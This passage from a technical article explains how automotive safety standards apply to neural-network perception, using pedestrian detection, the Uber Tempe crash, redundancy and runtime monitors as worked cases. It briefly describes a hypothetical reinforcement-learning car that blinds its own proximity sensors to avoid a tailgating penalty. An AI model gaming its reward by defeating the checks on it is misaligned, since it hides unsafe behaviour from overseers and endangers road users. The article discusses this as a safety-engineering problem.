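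CARIAD's remedy is the framework of Iyenghar and colleagues, which assigns higher ASILs to more effective test methods. Development teams at Volkswagen already use it, and one developer says it helped the team find "white spots" in its data selection. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a network that passes the ASIL B tests will make errors rarely enough.

Part 6 also rests on the assumption that rigorous development leads to acceptably low risk. Decades of industry experience support this assumption for programmed software, but nobody has a comparable record for networks. A table of methods for each ASIL would therefore make assessments more uniform, which has some value, but it would not add evidence that following the methods leads to acceptably low risk.

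An ASIL also may not be the right measure here. ASILs classify hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 does not assign ASILs to functional insufficiencies and instead uses acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A team could apply every method recommended for ASIL B to the detector that misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians and still not know whether 40 is too many.

Salay and Czarnecki wrote that the safety requirements and their ASIL should determine a learned component's maximum error rate, but did not say how to calculate it. ISO/PAS 8800 does not fully solve this either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. No one has yet done this for vehicles that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

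Until it has, the ASIL is most useful for the conventional parts around the network, such as the hardware, the code that prepares the images and any programmed checks on the output. For the network itself, the team should agree with the assessor on the test methods and acceptable error rates before training begins, and record the reasons for both. If they wait until the results are in, it will be hard to tell a justified threshold from one chosen because the network met it.

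## Finding hazards that arise when nothing has broken

Before a team can agree on acceptable error rates for a pedestrian detector, it has to know which errors can injure someone. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 covers only some of these errors, because the standard defines hazards to include only harm caused by a malfunction of the item. The analysis can leave out a detector's failure to detect a person in dark clothing, since the detector may be working as its developers built it.

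Salay and colleagues proposed their broader definition of a hazard with inattentive drivers in mind. They consider it too simple to treat inattention as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already requires manufacturers to deal with. Drivers may also lose skill and respond worse when they have to take over, even if they use the function exactly as the manual allows. Salay and colleagues would therefore extend the definition to include harm that comes from complex interactions between people and the vehicle without any malfunction. A note in the standard already gives the broader wording, "potential source of harm", and presents the narrower one as a restriction to the standard's scope.

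They did not think every odd behaviour of a learned component called for a wider definition of a hazard. In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The existing definition covers this odd behaviour because it results from a fault in the reward function.

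ISO 21448 now covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. A team can run one hazard analysis for both standards without waiting for a revision of ISO 26262, as long as the analysis includes hazards that arise without a malfunction. A driver who has lost skill but has not misused the system still seems to fit neither standard well.

### From weak training data to a collision

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the familiar sequence of fault, error and failure to learned components. With a pedestrian detector, his chain could run as follows:

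1. The developers collected few night-time images of people pushing bicycles. This is a limitation of the training data; the chain can also start with a limitation of the network's architecture.
2. The trained network therefore recognises such people poorly, which is an insufficiency in the model.
3. Someone pushes a bicycle across a dark road. This is the triggering condition.
4. The network gives a wrong output.
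5. The software that processes the output, for example with a plausibility check, does not compensate for the error.
6. The car takes an unsafe action, here by not braking.

Hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the network start a separate chain, which ISO 26262 already handles.

An error becomes a safety-related failure only at the fifth link, so the same miss can be harmless in one vehicle and deadly in another, depending on what surrounds the network. Engineers can break the chain in more than one place, for example by collecting more night images during design or by adding a check that runs while the car is driving. Burton recommends analysing the chain in both directions, forwards from each kind of insufficiency and backwards from failures found in validation. The team should also record whatever weakens a countermeasure, such as a shortage of the images it needs.

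### The analysis in five steps

Starting from the detector's output is more practical than starting at the beginning of the chain, where a team could list every weakness in its data but couldn't tell which ones matter. For emergency braking, the team first lists the ways the output can be wrong, then works out how the vehicle responds to each error, and then looks for conditions that could trigger that error.

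| Wrong output | What the vehicle does | Possible triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| No detection in many consecutive images | Does not brake | Dark clothing on an unlit road |
| Detection where there is nobody | Brakes hard for no reason | A life-size picture of a person on the back of a van |
| Person placed too far away | Brakes too late | A child, whose small size suggests a greater distance |
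| Class changes from image to image | Fails to predict the person's path | A person pushing a bicycle |
| Correct output, but late | Brakes too late | A crowded crossing with many objects to process |

The middle column depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the camera takes 20 images a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres between images. The tracking software, which follows each object from one image to the next, can make up for a single missed detection, but over ten misses in a row the car travels 7 metres. Burton adds that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is usable only once it defines who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

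The team can look for triggering conditions by going through the ODD one condition at a time. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) also lists use cases, foreseeable misuse and sensor limitations as sources of hazardous scenarios.

The fourth step is to rate the risk. In a malfunction analysis, the fault and the driving situation are usually independent. For example, a memory error is no more likely when a pedestrian is near. With an insufficiency, however, the trigger is part of the situation. Dark clothing on an unlit road makes a pedestrian hard for both the detector and the driver to see. A controllability rating that assumes average light would be too optimistic in the cases where the detector errs, so the team should include the triggering condition in the situation it rates.

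In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) instead applied ISO 26262's hazard analysis to five general limitations of neural networks. The late output in the table above comes from their list, where it appears as a lack of efficiency. They rated the controllability of false obstacles C2, because a driver could possibly regain control, and that of late outputs C3. But some limitations don't describe anything a vehicle does. Their list also includes a lack of explainability, which they describe as not directly hazardous, and it is hard to see what a severity rating for it would mean. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement and not on incident data or a wider panel of experts.

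The last step is to write a requirement on the whole system. For the picture on the van, a good requirement is that the vehicle shall brake hard only if the object's measured distance and closing speed mean that a collision is imminent. A van that keeps its distance then causes no hard braking. Requiring the radar to confirm the object first would not help, because the van is really there and the radar will confirm it. A team that looked only for broken parts would have had no reason to write the requirement on distance and closing speed.

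### Three methods applied to one cause

Suppose annotators labelled people pushing bicycles sometimes as pedestrians and sometimes as cyclists. The detector then switches between the two classes while the person crosses the road, and the tracking software starts over at every switch. How much of this a team discovers depends on the method it uses.

Guide-word analysis, or HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), comes from the chemical industry. A team combines a part of the design, a quantity and a short prompt (the guide word), such as a valve, its flow and "too much", then discusses what could cause that deviation and what would follow. On the link between the detector and the tracking software, "no" suggests a missed person, "late" a delayed detection and "other than" a wrong class. "Other than" could lead the team to the switching classes, but only if somebody thinks of changes over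 time. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks. According to *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016), there is also no systematic way to adapt the existing ones, so success depends heavily on who takes part.

A HAZOP of the running vehicle also tends to name "misclassification" as a cause without explaining it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for an underwater robot. The system-level analysis named misclassification as a possible cause of a crash but didn't cover any part of the system where the reason for it could be found. The team added a level for the steps of development, such as labelling, and another for the inside of the network.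 At the development level, the guide word "less" meant too little data instead of too little water, and the team traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing data.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part or process step could fail and what the effects would be. Torc's ML FMEA applies the version that factories use for production processes to the training pipeline, which it divides into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the road. A template lists failures, causes and countermeasures for each step. If data collection takes too long, for example, the developers may train on images from the wrong season, so the request should specify season and place. The team rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number.

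This method identifies causes that a HAZOP of the vehicle does not, and it makes a good checklist. The labelling mistake could still be missed, because labelling is not a separate step and label cleaning appears only in a healthcare example under preprocessing. Some countermeasures are poorly matched to their failures. For example, documenting data transformations does not fix badly chosen features. Multiplying the ratings can also mislead. A failure with severity 10 and other ratings of 2 and 3 scores 60, the same as one with severity 4 and other ratings of 5 and 3, although only the first may kill someone. Analysts also cannot rate the severity of a training mistake until they work out how the resulting error affects what the vehicle does. Torc presents the method as one part of a larger safety case and leaves a worked demonstration to later publications.

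System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. The team defines the accidents to prevent, draws the loop of sensors, controller, brakes and driver, identifies unsafe control actions, looks for scenarios that cause them, and derives requirements. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

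- The controller does not provide it when it should.
- The controller provides it when it should not.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon.

A team can easily overlook the hazard of braking that ends too soon. For example, the car starts to brake for a person, the detector changes the person's class, the tracking software starts again, and the car releases the brakes. STPA leads the team to this interaction even if the detector and the tracking software each meet their own specification. For this reason, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) recommends starting STPA before the ISO 26262 concept phase. But STPA does not rate risk, so the team still needs the ratings from ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 afterwards.

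STPA, as usually practised, also misses the labelling mistake. Of the 31 studies that Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed, 29 modelled only the system in operation. Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the development steps and for the layers of the network, and they tried it on an emergency braking system. They compare it with ordinary STPA mainly on the control loops, reasoning that a fuller model may reveal more hazards. That is plausible, but comparing control loops does not show how many hazards each method finds.

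Good comparative evidence is scarce. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) evaluates all of these methods for emergency braking, but it uses a theory of how people come to accept and use a technology, so its results probably reveal more about ease of adoption than about which hazards a team would miss. Until somebody runs the methods side by side and counts the hazards each one finds, it makes sense to use STPA or HAZOP on the vehicle to find the harmful outputs, and then a pipeline FMEA, with a labelling step added, to find their causes.

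### One feature under three standards

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, applies ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a single function, hands-off driving, in which the car steers on motorways while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. A learned component estimates from sensor data whether the car is inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the car offers the function only when the component places it inside. The hazardous case is a similar-looking road close to a motorway. The component wrongly places the car on the motorway, the driver accepts the offer and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

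Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM rather than an ASIL. They recorded the hazard as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. The result depends heavily on the exposure class, since the same hazard would be ASIL A with E3 and ASIL B with E4.

Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 requires the team to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation. The ratings were again S2 and C2, so the hazard that had passed under ISO 26262 now needed an assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues also traced it to a possible learning problem in the component. They assumed, without calculating it, that the risk was too high, and wrote a system requirement to use diverse sensing to keep the function within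 its ODD.

They used ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine more requirements from this one. For example, the component must combine GPS, camera and radar data, must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the GPS position is off by 5 metres, and must perform about equally well in urban, suburban and rural areas. At least five times a second, it must compute its confidence that the car is inside the ODD. If this confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way.

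In this example, ISO 21448 changed what the team had to do about a known hazard but did not reveal a new one. The team then used ISO/PAS 8800 to write requirements that machine-learning engineers can test. Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, and the requirements need more work. One of them requires at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the system makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the 99% limit allows 1,800 false ones. The two limits can agree only if a long run of wrong outputs counts as one error, which the requirement does not specify.

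Another requirement is that the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. On a motorway, slowing that much could cause the rear-end collision that the braking function's safety goal is meant to prevent. A safety reaction is also a vehicle behaviour, so it has to go through the same five steps as any other.

### The missing requirement in Tempe

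On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and tracked her until the collision.

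| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
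| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two design decisions explain the right-hand column. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. It also gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crossing. According to the NTSB, the software could still use a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The position measurements showed her moving steadily across the road, but the software stopped using the earlier measurements each time it changed her class.

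The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Even without this delay, it could not have prevented the collision within its braking limits. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. The system was also designed not to brake at maximum just to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other.

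The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash; she had been looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training prepared them for this, but nobody had turned the hazard into a requirement on the system.

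In Burton's terms, the unstable classification was the wrong output, and the path prediction failed to compensate for it. A better classifier might have saved the woman, but the missing requirement was that the vehicle shall predict a moving object's path from its measured movement, even if its class is uncertain. Uber made essentially this change after the crash. It kept the tracking history when the class changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. It also classified the woman correctly, so the result does not show how much the new path prediction would have achieved alone.

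### Requirements on the whole system

An analysis of this kind might lead to the following requirements for a driverless vehicle in a city. The numbers are placeholders until the team derives its own from a vehicle-level safety target.

| Subject | Example requirement | Hazard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the ODD | The vehicle shall operate only on mapped roads, at up to 50 km/h, and not in heavy rain or on unlit roads at night | The detector misses people in rain or darkness |
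| Leaving the ODD | The vehicle shall measure rain and light independently of the detector, and start to slow within 1 second when either passes its limit | The detector keeps working outside its ODD, with more errors |
| Uncertain class | The vehicle shall keep an object's movement history when its class changes | The vehicle fails to predict that a person will cross |
| Unknown object | The vehicle shall assume that an unclassified object beside the lane may enter it, and adjust its speed | The vehicle treats a person as a static object |
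| Disagreeing sensors | If camera and radar disagree about an object ahead for more than 0.3 seconds, the vehicle shall slow until they agree or it has stopped | One of the sensors misses a person |
| Unavoidable collision | The vehicle shall brake fully even if it can no longer prevent the impact | A late detection leads to an impact at full speed |

A limit on the ODD does little unless something enforces it. Uber's software would not start outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to enforce the rules on weather, and Uber did not restrict driving in the dark. A driverless vehicle has no operator to enforce limits, so each limit in the first row needs a matching measurement in the second.

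Uncertainty in detection can also limit how fast the vehicle may drive. Suppose tests show that in moderate rain the detector reliably finds pedestrians only within 15 metres. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. To stop within 15 metres, it must drive no faster than about 38 km/h. The team can require a lower speed in rain or improve the detector until 50 km/h is acceptable.

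None of these requirements relies on the detector's confidence score. A rule such as "slow down if confidence falls below 0.8" works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct, as Burton explains. Even then, the rule covers only objects that the detector has reported. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, she has no score, and the vehicle can react to her only if another sensor or an earlier image has shown that something is there.

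## Dividing the requirements between learned and conventional parts

The hazard analysis produces requirements on the whole vehicle. The engineers then assign each one to a part, such as the neural network, the radar or the brake controller. These choices determine how much they must later show about the network. If conventional software can meet a requirement without the network, the engineers can use the methods of ISO 26262 unchanged, so it makes sense to assign the network as few safety requirements as possible.

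### Deciding whether the function needs machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki put the choice between a learned and a programmed component at the start of software development. Under their requirement MLIN1, the team must check whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement and, if so, use one. The main criterion is whether anyone can specify the safety requirement completely.

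They compare a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres, which nobody can specify completely, with one to detect all obstacles within 10 metres. They think engineers can specify the obstacle requirement precisely and meet it with radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and ordinary signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that stops for all obstacles stops for all pedestrians. If the function only has to avoid hitting people, the team can adopt the obstacle requirement and program it conventionally.

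Salay and Czarnecki mention an exception in which a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person. A more common exception is prediction. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²), a car can stop within 10 metres only at speeds up to about 30 km/h. At higher speeds it needs a longer range or has to anticipate who will step into the road, and knowing that an object is a pedestrian helps it do that.

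The stronger requirement, to brake for every obstacle, may make a car brake for a drifting plastic bag. On a motorway, that is the ASIL C hazard of braking for no reason, so the team has to check the new requirement against both safety goals. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest splitting a component that has both kinds of requirement. In emergency braking, a programmed obstacle detector could handle last-moment braking at low speed, and the network could detect obstacles earlier, as is necessary at higher speeds.

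### Patterns for containing a learned component

If the function does need a network, the team can surround it with conventional parts. Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to do this, each of which applies only under a certain condition.

| Pattern | How it works | When a team can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety envelope | A programmed component meets the safety requirement alone, and the network only optimises behaviour within the limits it sets | The team can strengthen the safety requirement until it is completely specifiable |
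| Low-confidence fallback (Simplex) | The system uses the network's output unless its confidence is low, then switches to a conservative rule | A verifiably safe rule and a confidence measure are available |
| Runtime monitor | A programmed check disables the function if the network violates a known constraint | A partial specification and a safe state exist |
| Diverse redundancy | Several different models process the same scene, and the system combines their outputs | Different kinds of model are available |

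The safety envelope gives the network the least responsibility for safety, because safety does not depend on the network's output at all. Salay and Czarnecki describe its aim as a zero error rate, which is too optimistic for perception because a programmed obstacle detector can still miss an object that reflects little laser light.

Their example of a fallback uses the rule that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. If the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the system treats any object below that height as a pedestrian. This makes the car cautious around many objects that aren't people, but only while the network is unsure. The weakness is that the rule depends on a low-confidence report, so the system never applies it if the network labels a person as a post with high confidence or doesn't report her at all.

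A fallback also protects only the functions it covers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which analyses a variant of this pattern, notes that Simplex designs usually assume certain independent components are correct. If the safety layer checks obstacle detection but not lane detection, the guarantee does not cover lane-detection errors.

The same height rule can come before the network. Salay and Czarnecki call this a gated architecture: the programmed rule classifies whatever it can and passes only the remaining inputs to the network. This is efficient, but the network can't correct the rule's mistakes. If the sensors measure a man and the ladder he is carrying upright as one tall object, the rule rejects him and the network never processes that input.

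### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a team meets a high ASIL with two parts of lower ASIL, if the parts are independent and each can meet the safety requirement by itself. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives two of the permitted splits: ASIL D into two ASIL B parts, and ASIL C into one ASIL A part and one ASIL B part. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts add up to the original level.

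In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) assign the network's original ASIL to a monitor and treat the network as QM. Counting ASIL D as 4 and QM as 0, an ASIL D requirement is split 4 + 0. Before making this split, the team has to analyse whether a single cause could disable both parts, or whether a failure of one could spread to the other, and remove any such causes.

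They also consider redundant networks without a separate monitor. They ask for at least three networks, with different inputs or different models, training data and development teams. Even then, each network may need the safety measures of the original ASIL unless the team can justify a decomposition.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) pairs a perception network that performs an ASIL D function with a simple monitor developed to ASIL B, and presents this as ASIL decomposition. But the monitor contributes only 2 of the 4 points that ASIL D requires, so the network would still have to reach ASIL B, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how a network can do so.

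### Why two networks miss the same pedestrian

Two networks rarely miss pedestrians independently, so adding a second network helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If each misses 4% of pedestrians, both would miss the same person only 0.16% of the time if their misses were independent. However, a person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for both networks to detect, and two networks trained on the same images share whatever gaps and labelling mistakes those images contain.

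Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate what this does to the pair. Let p be the probability that each network fails, and ρ the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both fail is then

ρ × p × (1 − p) + p²

The table applies the formula to the detector that misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians and to a much better one.

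| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 40 in 1,000 | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.58 | 24 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.71 | 29 in 1,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the better pair a hundred times worse than it would be if the networks failed independently. With a correlation of 0.58, the pair can never be more than about 1.7 times as good as a single network, however much the team improves both networks.

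The two higher correlations come from Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with small networks that recognise handwritten letters. Pairs trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Training the two networks on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the starting weights or adding a layer to one network barely changed it. On the images where both networks were most certain, the correlation was close to 1. Neither a vote between the networks nor a fallback triggered by low confidence would catch such shared errors.

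Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not nearly enough for the pair to count as independent. A special training objective reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the complete system directly.

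Handwriting differs greatly from road traffic, so the exact figures will not carry over to pedestrian detectors, though the direction of the result probably will. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that different models' errors on the same data were positively correlated, using tables, images and text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models shared more of their errors. If the same holds for perception, networks may become less useful as backups for each other as they improve.

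Teams can at least measure the overlap for their own detectors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define two measures that do not depend on how the system combines the outputs. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. For example, if an image contains a person whom two detectors both find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Any voting scheme gives a result between these two values. It cannot exceed coverage because voting cannot recover an object that every detector missed.

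The voting rule for combining the detectors' outputs determines which safety goal benefits. Accepting every object that any detector reports reduces missed pedestrians but adds false detections, and requiring the detectors to agree has the opposite effect. Nagao and Machida count both kinds of error together, so a team working on emergency braking should calculate the measures separately for each kind of error.

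Two camera networks trained on similar data are therefore a poor basis for splitting ASIL D into two ASIL B parts. Salay and Czarnecki's example of redundancy, in which several types of model are trained on the same data, may not be diverse enough. Those models differ more than the networks in the handwriting experiments did, but the team would have to show that their errors differ too. A camera network and a programmed obstacle detector with its own radar make a better pair, although the team still has to look for common causes of failure, such as heavy spray that affects both sensors.

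### Allocating the safety measures of a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, use their battery-charge estimator to show in detail how to allocate requirements between a network and a monitor. The network estimates the charge from the battery's voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a battery that is already full. In extreme cases this leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably and can release gas into the passenger compartment.

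A simple conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent an error from leading to thermal runaway. Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor because the rest of the car uses its output like a sensor reading. This lets them start from Table D.9 in Part 5 of ISO 26262, which lists safety measures for sensors. Typical sensor failures are a reading outside the valid range, a constant offset, a reading stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation.

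They then assigned each measure to the monitor or the network, depending on which it concerned. The measures assigned to the network became three AI-specific concerns, AIC1 to AIC3.

| Safety measure | Assigned to | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare redundant inputs or models | Monitor | Offset, stuck reading |
| Check that related sensors agree | Monitor | Offset, oscillation |
| Check that the output is plausible | Monitor | Offset, out of range |
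| Detect abnormal behaviour during operation | Network (AIC1) | Stuck reading, oscillation |
| Compare the output for test patterns with the expected output | Network (AIC2) | Stuck reading, offset |
| Detect invalid input ranges and respond correctly | Network (AIC3) | Out of range |

Conventional tests from ISO 26262 are enough for the monitor's measures. The three concerns need the process in ISO/PAS 8800 and additional tests, such as adding noise to the inputs. For AIC2, Skoglund and colleagues injected faults into the network's input data. They also require evidence that the training data is representative and stays valid over time, because a battery's behaviour changes as it ages.

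The network keeps some of the safety requirements even though all four failures appear in both halves of the table. In the pattern, Skoglund and colleagues require the complex component to keep some of these requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every one of that component's failure modes. Their monitor handles only some of them. It guards against the most severe consequence, but an estimate that is wrong by 15 percentage points in the middle of the range may never trigger it.

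Shared inputs are another concern. If the monitor and the network read the same voltage sensor and its reading sticks, the monitor checks a wrong estimate against the same wrong voltage. Voltage is the worst input to share, because voltage errors disturbed the estimate more than current or temperature errors did in the fault injection tests. A separate voltage measurement for the monitor would help. Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work, so their example shows how to allocate the requirements but not whether the monitor meets its share.

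### What a blocking monitor cannot do for emergency braking

Applying the same condition to a pedestrian detector gives a less favorable result. A monitor that blocks outputs can stop the car from acting on a false detection, for example by rejecting a request for hard braking when the radar shows no imminent collision. But the monitor cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no braking request to block.

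Earlier, unnecessary braking on a motorway was rated ASIL C, and failing to brake for a pedestrian was rated ASIL A when a driver was at the wheel. In a car with a driver, the monitor can take over the ASIL C requirement, leaving the detector with only the ASIL A one. This greatly reduces the integrity level required of the detector and needs only a small amount of conventional software. It works because the driver is still responsible for braking, so blocking the function leaves the car in an acceptable state.

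In the driverless vehicle, failing to brake was rated ASIL D, and a blocking monitor cannot prevent this failure. The vehicle needs a second path that can start braking by itself, such as the programmed obstacle detector. Any requirement that this path cannot meet, such as slowing early for a child who is about to run into the road, stays with the network.

### Judging a monitor by its effect on the vehicle

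A monitor can detect many of a network's errors and still prevent few accidents, or it can prevent accidents by hardly letting the car drive. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore define three measures. They use a safety score S and a mission score M, each added up over what happens after a prediction and averaged over the test cases:

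- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the network would cause without a monitor.

Guerin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic braking. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, usually while smoke, sun glare or another disturbance degraded the image. A monitor stopped the car if contrast was too low or if detections changed implausibly from one image to the next.

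| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first evaluation, the monitor caught about three quarters of the images with errors and raised few false alarms. In the second, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. It prevented only half of these accidents and reduced driving time by 80%.

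That last figure is worse than a real car's would be, because the first alarm ended the run. But the safety score was too favorable, since it counted a sudden stop as harmless, and stopping may cause an accident if a truck is close behind. A team should include such harm in S, and the safety gain can then be negative. Guerin and colleagues found a negative gain with a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor sometimes rejected a good site when no other safe one was available.

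Yang and Wang's results look better, partly because their test was easier. They defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that their monitor checks. The rule requires the detector to find a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of these violations. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. These results do not show how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

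In the two missed cases, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it stores what each object really is, but a car on the road has no such record. The absence of false alarms in 100 runs is also limited evidence, because by their own calculation it is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about one false alarm in 28 runs. If each alarm leads to hard braking, that rate could be far too high.

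### End-to-end driving models

All of these allocations assume that the system has parts with separate functions. An end-to-end driving model, which maps sensor data directly to a planned path or driving commands, has no such parts. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at component level. They added that an end-to-end network sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set than a programmed architecture with learned components.

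Researchers have since begun to write safety arguments for systems that do not follow this advice. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) present one for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives from camera images, follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. Because a passenger can tell such a car to reverse or overtake, the hazard analysis has to include dangerous instructions.

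Yu and colleagues divide the argument by driving situation instead of by component. They list nine situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. For each, the safety case has to show that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They include the safe instructions in the hazard analysis because the car cannot reach its destination if the model rejects every instruction.

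This gives the team smaller claims to test, which is useful if there are no components to test separately. However, it does not move any responsibility away from the model, because the same network that might misread the road also has to detect dangerous instructions. The safety case covers only driving in a simulator, and Yu and colleagues have not yet extended it to ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions.

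*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles, using delayed steering as the hazardous event. It finds the existing solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for such models. It also notes that assurance is now split between the upstream company that provides the model and the downstream company that builds it into a vehicle. A carmaker may therefore need evidence about training that only its supplier has.

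Even with an end-to-end model, engineers can put conventional software at the output interface. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that corrects the final driving command. Each of its rules comes from an established model of traffic safety or vehicle dynamics and sets a single limit on throttle, brake or steering. The guard raised task success by 15%, and developers can add it without retraining the driving model.

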